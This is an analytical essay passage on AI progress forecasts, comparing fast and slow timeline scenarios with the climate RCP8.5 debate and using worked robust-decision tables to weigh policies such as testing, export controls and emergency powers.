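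Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that by November, AI's boost to research progress at Anthropic had caught up with the scenario and was about five months ahead of it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that since October 2025, benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before for Anthropic's models, but 1.4 times as fast across all developers' models. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Progress may therefore be ahead of *AI 2027*'s schedule at Anthropic and behind it elsewhere. It is too early to tell whether the scenario's central prediction, superintelligence by the end of 2027, will come true.

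During 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed back their forecast dates for advanced AI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved the dates earlier again, mainly because new models had kept to the faster trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought AI would need to replace a company's programmers from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made a further small move in August.

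| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Human-level AI | 2027 most likely, with somewhat later medians |
| Start of 2026 | A company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), with a similar shift by Lifland |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
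| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (all the authors) |

Other forecasters changed their dates in the same way. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracked people and groups who had published at least two precise forecasts. During 2025, only one moved to an earlier date, while several moved to later ones. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

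### What past misses say about a future slowdown

The forecasting misses of 2026 are good evidence that typical forecasts of AI's skill at well-defined software tasks have been too low. Forecasters should probably raise their short-term estimates for such tasks.

These misses are weaker evidence against a later slowdown, partly because they are less independent than they seem. LEAP's panel, Cotra, the OECD and *AI 2027* all misjudged the same burst of progress. FutureSearch's record suggests that forecasters react to the same few model releases, so a disappointing year could shift all their forecasts in the opposite direction. The misses also can't explain why *AI 2027* drew so many more readers than any slow scenario in April 2025, since most of them happened later.

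Only some of the possible causes of a slowdown have been properly tested. Developers have faced a shortage of web text and worked around it. But nobody has yet blockaded Taiwan, passed a binding limit on frontier training or cut off the leading developers' funding, so the failure of earlier slow forecasts is almost no evidence of what any of these would do to progress.

Extrapolating from trends can also overestimate progress. Fisher and Severini recount that in the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams extended the doubling of coal output into a general law of acceleration, and concluded that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal output had been doubling, but he couldn't infer from that when the doubling would stop.

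A rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much we can infer from the absence of a past slowdown alone. If something hasn't happened in n years, and nothing else is known, the chance that it happens next year is 1/(n + 2). METR's data cover about seven years, from 2019 to 2026, without a lasting slowdown. The rule therefore gives a 1/9 (11%) chance that one begins in 2027, and a 4/12 (about 33%) chance that one begins by the end of 2030. A forecaster who knows more has reason to lower these estimates because of automated research and to raise them because of the growing strain on money, power and chips.

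## Whether attention to fast scenarios distorts preparation and policy

The shortage of slow scenarios does harm mainly if it changes officials' decisions, and some critics think it does. The precise claim is that people who plan mainly for fast progress make worse choices than they otherwise would, on average across all plausible speeds, weighted by how likely each speed is.

A critic who claims that attention to fast scenarios distorts preparation and policy has to show that expecting fast progress changed a decision, and that the new decision does more harm than good on average. A precaution that turns out to be unnecessary doesn't prove this. A town that raises its flood wall and then has ten dry years may still have decided well.

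### Urgency and power

People can use urgency to justify skipping the usual checks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning of people who expect the first developer of superintelligence to dominate the world. They expect the leader's advantage to grow once AI can do AI research. Better AI would then produce new weapons and defences, until the leader could easily disarm every rival. They don't claim to know that their side will win, so they treat each step that keeps it ahead as a competitive necessity.

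If progress is fast and a lead of a few months could decide so much, spending a year on hearings and safety tests looks reckless. But a country that skips them to gain that lead gets little in return if progress turns out to be slow. Amadori and colleagues describe what people argue, which is not evidence that a government acted on it.

US export controls on AI chips are a better case, because an expectation of fast progress seems to have shaped them. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord writes that the White House considered the danger that controls would push China to build its own chip industry, but was thinking about short timelines. The controls have to work for only a few years if AI transforms the world by 2028, but by 2035 China will have had 13 years to improve its chips and may have pulled ahead. Nobody yet knows whether expecting fast progress made the policy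 worse, because the controls still hold back Chinese developers and the backfire Ord describes would come later.

Expecting fast progress can also encourage the race that Fisher and Severini describe. One reader of *Broad Timelines* argued that work aimed at an early arrival of AI does little damage if AI arrives late. Another replied that Anthropic and others use the possibility of an early arrival to justify building frontier AI themselves, though this is only one person's impression.

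Governments can act suddenly without being prompted by scenarios. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the US government issued a directive on 12 June suspending all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had already released both models, so officials were responding to existing AI, whatever they expected to come next.

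### Work that takes years

Ord thinks people who work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that pay off slowly, such as founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department. He isn't sure, because it is hard to know how the whole community divides its effort.

One of his examples is a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if time were no concern. Someone who put the chance at 60% would keep only 40%. Even then, a slow project worth three times as much as the best quick one would remain the better choice until the chance of finishing too late exceeded two-thirds. Short timelines are therefore a reason to drop some slow projects, but not the most valuable ones.

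A related complaint is that fast scenarios draw money away from harms that build up gradually, such as fraud, biased hiring software or the loss of entry-level jobs. To prove this, a critic would need to document a budget cut made because of fast scenarios, and give reason to believe that the money would otherwise have gone to those harms rather than to something unrelated to AI. Ord offers no such case, and without one this is the weakest part of the distortion claim.

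### When a predicted date passes

When forecasters name a year, they usually mean a median or most likely date. Ord observes that most people treat it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects some of these complaints in 2027, because many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction.

The forecasts are much less precise than a single year suggests. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of it arriving by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range of three to 100 years away. He thinks an intelligent policymaker would sum up such a forecast by saying that the forecaster has no idea when it will happen.

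Loose definitions make the problem worse. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* contrasts two company leaders' definitions of human-level AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei requires a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, while Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman would accept one that can turn $100,000 into $1 million. When a forecast date passes, people using different definitions can disagree about whether the forecast came true, and each can be right by their own definition.

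A loss of credibility would matter most if progress turned out slow, because warnings would then have to keep people's attention for decades. Ord worries that in such a world, people concerned about catastrophic risk could lose much of their influence by 2035. But slow forecasts can discredit people too. Officials who heard in early 2026 that AI was years from doing a day's worth of programming have reason to doubt the people who told them.

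### Preparing too little, too late

The opposite claim is that governments prepare too little and too late, and that this does more harm if progress is fast. Ord accepts this claim and thinks governments, universities and civil society should do more to guard against the early arrival of advanced AI, even though AI-risk specialists may already be doing too much. Both claims can be true because they apply to different groups.

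Ord describes two mistakes that officials make when experts disagree. One is to choose whichever credible date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts also consider that outcome credible. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to resolve, which he expects to happen only when it is too late for anything but crude responses. Budget forecasts that assume AI will change little come close to the first mistake.

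The best available numbers on the stakes come from the survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It counted an event as a catastrophe if more than a tenth of humanity died within five years. The table gives the median expert's answers for slow and rapid progress up to 2030:

| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
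| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk by 2100 | About 30% | About 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk up to 2030 by about 12 and the risk over the century by five. Respondents optimistic and pessimistic about AI agreed that this is because faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before one on this scale occurred.

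Even a small chance of rapid progress can account for much of the danger. Suppose a planner gives it a 14% chance, the economists' average in Karger and colleagues' survey, and treats every other future as slow. Up to 2030, rapid progress contributes 0.14 × 1% = 0.14 percentage points of risk, and slow progress contributes 0.86 × 0.08%, or about 0.07. Rapid progress therefore accounts for two-thirds of the risk in that period. Its share falls to about 45% over the whole century, so the case for concentrating on fast progress is strongest for dangers in the next few years.

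Fast progress could also concentrate power directly. The median expert sees about a 25% chance that, if progress is fast, at least two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. AI would make surveillance, censorship and repression easier, even if no one used a fast scenario to justify them. Legal limits on surveillance and emergency powers therefore help prepare for fast progress as well as protect against overreacting to it.

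These estimates have serious limits. Nobody can check how well a forecaster judges a 0.08% chance of something that has never happened. They also measure how dangerous each world is, not how much preparation would help. If governments could do nothing to reduce the risk from rapid progress, the higher number would not justify spending money to prepare for it.

The same survey gives some reason to doubt that governments will always act late. Experts put the chance of an AI-caused event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage at 62% by 2050, and they give a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Together these imply roughly a 15% chance by 2031. The median expert, however, sees a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU will have restricted an AI release on safety grounds by 2030. Experts apparently expect at least one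 government to act before a major disaster, though one restriction could be far too little.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

Climate researchers have argued for years about whether an extreme scenario, RCP8.5, misled planners. Climate modellers needed a few pathways for future greenhouse gases to put into their models. According to RealClimate (2026), the energy and economic modellers who supplied them had no time to develop new ones, so they picked four existing pathways that covered nearly the whole published range and left the social and economic stories for later. RCP8.5 was the highest of the four. The 8.5 is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases would trap in 2100.

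Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that RCP8.5 stood at about the 90th percentile of the scenarios without climate policy. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* points out that the published scenarios were never designed to be equally likely, so being in the top tenth of them doesn't mean having a one-in-ten chance. Similarly, nobody can work out the odds of fast AI progress by counting fast scenarios.

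Pielke and Ritchie (2021), in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, note that an extreme pathway helped scientists distinguish the effect of greenhouse gases from natural variation and compare their results with older studies. According to them, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) then labelled it the only "business as usual" pathway of the four. Readers took that to mean the most likely future without new policies. Their earlier paper, *Systemic Misuse of Scenarios in Climate Research and Assessment* (2020), traces the mistake partly to different users' demands, which made it harder to distinguish pathways for exploring the climate from pathways for making policy. Hausfather and colleagues also blame poor communication between the modellers who wrote the scenarios and the scientists who used them.

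### The dispute over RCP8.5

Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised the "business as usual" label for RCP8.5 in a 2020 comment in *Nature*, which the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) summarises. RCP8.5 required a fivefold increase in emissions from coal by 2100, although coal use seemed to have peaked. Existing policies pointed to about 3°C of warming, rather than the 5°C associated with RCP8.5. Hausfather and Peters feared that presenting the extreme as probable would make people give up and would exaggerate the cost of climate action. They also warned that if scenarios are published without likelihoods, readers will assign their own. GO-Science and the OECD take that risk by publishing AI scenarios without probabilities.

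Pielke and Ritchie went further and called the misuse one of the most significant failures of scientific integrity this century. They counted almost 7,200 papers that used RCP8.5 between the start of 2020 and mid-June 2021. They added that the US government had used IPCC scenarios to estimate the cost of carbon emissions, and that consultancies were selling forecasts based on those scenarios.

Several scientists disagreed with Pielke and Ritchie in *Climate Scenarios and Reality*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. A group at NASA replied that counting the papers that use RCP8.5 doesn't show whether the papers' results depend on the scenario being realistic. Another scientist was using RCP8.5 to study what happens as the Earth passes certain temperatures, and the scenario can show this even if the world never follows that path. Pielke and Ritchie's count therefore shows that researchers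 used RCP8.5 widely, but not how many of them reached wrong conclusions.

Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended the scenario itself in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). RCP8.5 matched total emissions so far to within 1%, and they considered it the best match up to mid-century. They saw scenarios as planning tools that should cover a range of outcomes without assigning likelihoods, which nobody could calculate. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match relied on very uncertain estimates of land-use emissions. Without those, existing policies led to emissions closer to the two middle pathways.

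The two sides were partly discussing different periods. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium notes that the pathways produce similar climates for the next two decades, so RCP8.5 could be useful for planning drainage for 2040 but misleading for estimating damage in 2100. A close match in the early years was weak evidence about the later ones. For 2100, Hausfather and Peters have had the stronger argument.

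In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) judge emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor to be implausible, because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, describes the seven new climate scenarios that replace the earlier set. The highest leads to 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.7°C for its predecessor in the same climate model. All seven assume some climate policy. The middle one freezes policies as they stood in 2025 and comes with a warning not to treat it as the most likely, though the scenarios still have no probabilities attached.

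The new climate scenarios also fixed a problem that the OECD's scenario of stalled AI progress shares. The previous climate scenarios used data up to 2015, so several of their "future" years had already passed when the IPCC published its report in 2021. The new ones match observed emissions up to 2023 and diverge only after 2025.

Retiring the old scenario, RCP8.5, did political damage. In May 2026, President Trump declared it "wrong" and claimed that the UN's climate panel had just admitted this. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, explain that the panel had made no such admission, but right-leaning media spread the story quickly. This is a documented case of the loss of credibility that Ord fears for AI, and it happened even though high warming remains possible. In the new highest scenario, temperatures keep rising after 2100 and by 2150 roughly reach the level that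 RCP8.5 produced.

A warning can also look wrong because people heeded it. Chris Field and Marcia McNutt argued in Issues in Science and Technology that warnings about a high-emissions future encouraged the technology and policies that then made it unlikely. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that real progress explains only about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C gap between RCP8.5 and the new middle scenario. The rest exists because RCP8.5 was never a likely baseline. If a fast AI scenario helped bring about a treaty that slowed AI, the scenario's critics would also find it hard to tell whether it had been a bad forecast or a successful warning.

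### Where the comparison fails

The largest difference between the climate and AI cases is the direction of the errors. Emissions have been lower than RCP8.5 projected, whereas AI progress in 2026 outpaced most forecasts and passed the point where the OECD's scenario had it stalling before the OECD published that scenario. The outdated AI scenarios that governments have on file are therefore more likely to be slow ones.

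No AI scenario has the status that the high-emissions climate scenario RCP8.5 had. *AI 2027* is famous, but it isn't a standard input for thousands of researchers, and finance ministries don't base their budgets on it. It can still influence what officials worry about.

Climate scientists can also estimate, within a known range, how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause. Nobody has a comparable model of how much harm would follow from a given AI timeline. Climate scenarios also differ mostly in degree, so a sea wall built for 4°C of warming still works at 2°C, though it costs more than necessary. Fast and slow AI progress can call for opposite policies, as with export controls, so preparing for the extreme isn't necessarily the safe choice.

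New generations of climate scenarios come out every six or seven years. AI scenarios need revising far more often, but their errors also become clear sooner.

### Choosing without agreed odds

Robust decision making, a method developed by Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, starts with a proposed policy, whereas planners usually start with what will probably happen and then choose the best policy for it. Analysts test the policy in hundreds or thousands of computer-generated futures to find the conditions in which it fails. They then revise it to guard against those failures, test it again, and compare the tradeoffs of each version. People who disagree about how likely each future is may still agree on a policy that does reasonably well in most of them.

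GO-Science recommends a simpler method than RAND's, which is to stress-test a policy against a few written scenarios. A team can do this in an afternoon, but it will find only the failures that occur in those scenarios. RAND's method can find combinations of conditions that nobody had thought to write a scenario about, but it needs a model of how the policy works, and the model's assumptions may be wrong.

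An example with invented losses shows how a choice can be robust. A government can prepare for fast progress, prepare for slow progress, or adopt a staged plan that takes cheap steps now and expensive ones only if agreed signposts appear. Lower numbers are better:

| Plan | Loss if slow | Loss if fast | Expected loss at a 30% chance of fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for fast | 20 | 30 | 23 | 15 |
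| Prepare for slow | 5 | 100 | 33.5 | 70 |
| Staged plan | 10 | 40 | 19 | 10 |

If p is the chance of fast progress, the expected losses are 20 + 10p for the fast plan, 5 + 95p for the slow plan and 10 + 30p for the staged plan. The staged plan beats the slow plan when p is above 5/65, or about 8%, and beats the fast plan when p is below 50%. The economists' 14% chance of rapid progress falls between those limits, as does 35%, the low end of Lifland and colleagues' range for AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028. The two figures refer to different milestones, but people with such different expectations could choose the same plan.

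A plan's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss any of the plans would have in the same world. If progress is fast, the staged plan loses 40 and the fast plan loses 30, so the staged plan's regret is 10. If progress is slow, its regret is 5. Its largest regret is therefore 10, which is the lowest maximum of the three plans. Regret has the advantage of needing no probabilities, but as a result it gives a very unlikely world as much weight as a likely one.

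The distortion claim and its opposite both fit this example. If the chance of fast progress is 5%, a government that prepares for it expects to lose 20.5, about twice the 9.75 it would lose by preparing for slow progress. If the chance is 30%, preparing for slow progress costs 14.5 more than the staged plan, while preparing for fast progress costs only 4 more. The dispute is therefore partly about probability, but it also depends on the losses, and changing them can overturn the result:

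| What changes | New losses (slow, fast) | Plan with the lowest expected loss | Plan with the smallest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expensive steps come too late | Staged: 10, 80 | Slow plan below about 18%, fast plan above | Fast plan |
| Emergency powers outlast the emergency | Fast plan: 60, 30 | Staged plan from 8% to 83% | Staged plan |
| Preparation hardly helps if progress is fast | Fast plan: 20, 90; staged: 10, 95 | Slow plan up to 50%, staged plan up to 67% | Staged plan |

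In the first row, the staged plan is not the best choice at any probability. It stops having the smallest regret after a much smaller change, once its loss in the fast world rises from 40 to more than 45. A staged plan therefore has to move quickly once its signposts appear. If the expensive steps take 18 months, the time horizon will double five times in that period at the current pace, and AI will be able to handle tasks 32 times as long as when the signposts appeared.

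The second row describes the concern of critics who oppose giving governments power in a hurry. A new agency with too much money wastes some of it for a few years, but a government that has gained control over AI companies or its citizens' data may never give up that control. The third row describes people who think governments could do almost nothing useful if progress is fast. These people should mostly prepare for slow progress, even if they consider fast progress fairly likely.

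### Policies for both worlds and for one

Some policies are worth having at any speed, while others are a bet on one:

| Policy | If progress is slow | If progress is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing of AI systems | Helps buyers and regulators judge AI that people already use | Gives early warning of dangerous abilities |
| Stronger cyber defence | Needed, since experts expect losses to more than double from 2025 to 2031 | Needed more urgently |
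| Regular data on how firms use AI and whom they hire | Shows whether adoption is harming workers | Shows when to begin the expensive steps |
| Income support that grows automatically with unemployment | Costs little if few people lose their jobs | Works without waiting for a new law |
| Training inspectors and founding research institutes | Has time to pay off | Much of it comes too late |
| Retraining for jobs that AI is expected to eliminate by 2028 | Trains people to leave jobs that still exist | Helps only if the new jobs last |
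| Export controls on chips | May help a rival build its own industry | Can protect a lead during the critical years |
| One national AI project with few outside checks | Concentrates power and removes competition for little gain | Might make security and control easier, but concentrates power when it is most dangerous |
| Cutting staff in advance because AI will improve | Services fail when it doesn't | May work, if the AI is reliable enough |
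| Waiting for clearer evidence | Usually affordable | Leaves only crude emergency measures |

The first four policies suit both slow and fast progress because their value doesn't depend on when advanced AI arrives. Spending on income support, for example, rises with the number of people out of work, so nobody has to predict that number. But these policies can fail if they are too small. A testing institute with 20 staff might test every important model if progress is slow but fall far behind if it is fast, so its budget should be able to grow without a new political decision.

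A policy that suits only fast progress or only slow progress can still be worthwhile. Training inspectors is a sensible bet on slow progress because it is cheap and can't be done quickly later. Export controls may be a sensible bet on fast progress if someone reviews them every year or two to check whether a rival's chips are catching up.

Emergency powers are the hardest case. If progress is fast, a government might have to stop a training run within hours, which is too little time to pass a law. If progress is slow, the same power could sit unused for a decade and then be used for something else. A legislature can reduce this danger by writing the law now, tying the power to a specific finding by an independent testing body, and making it expire after 90 days unless the legislature votes to renew it. Officials would then have most of the speed they need if progress is fast, and the government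 would have to keep justifying the power in public if progress is slow.
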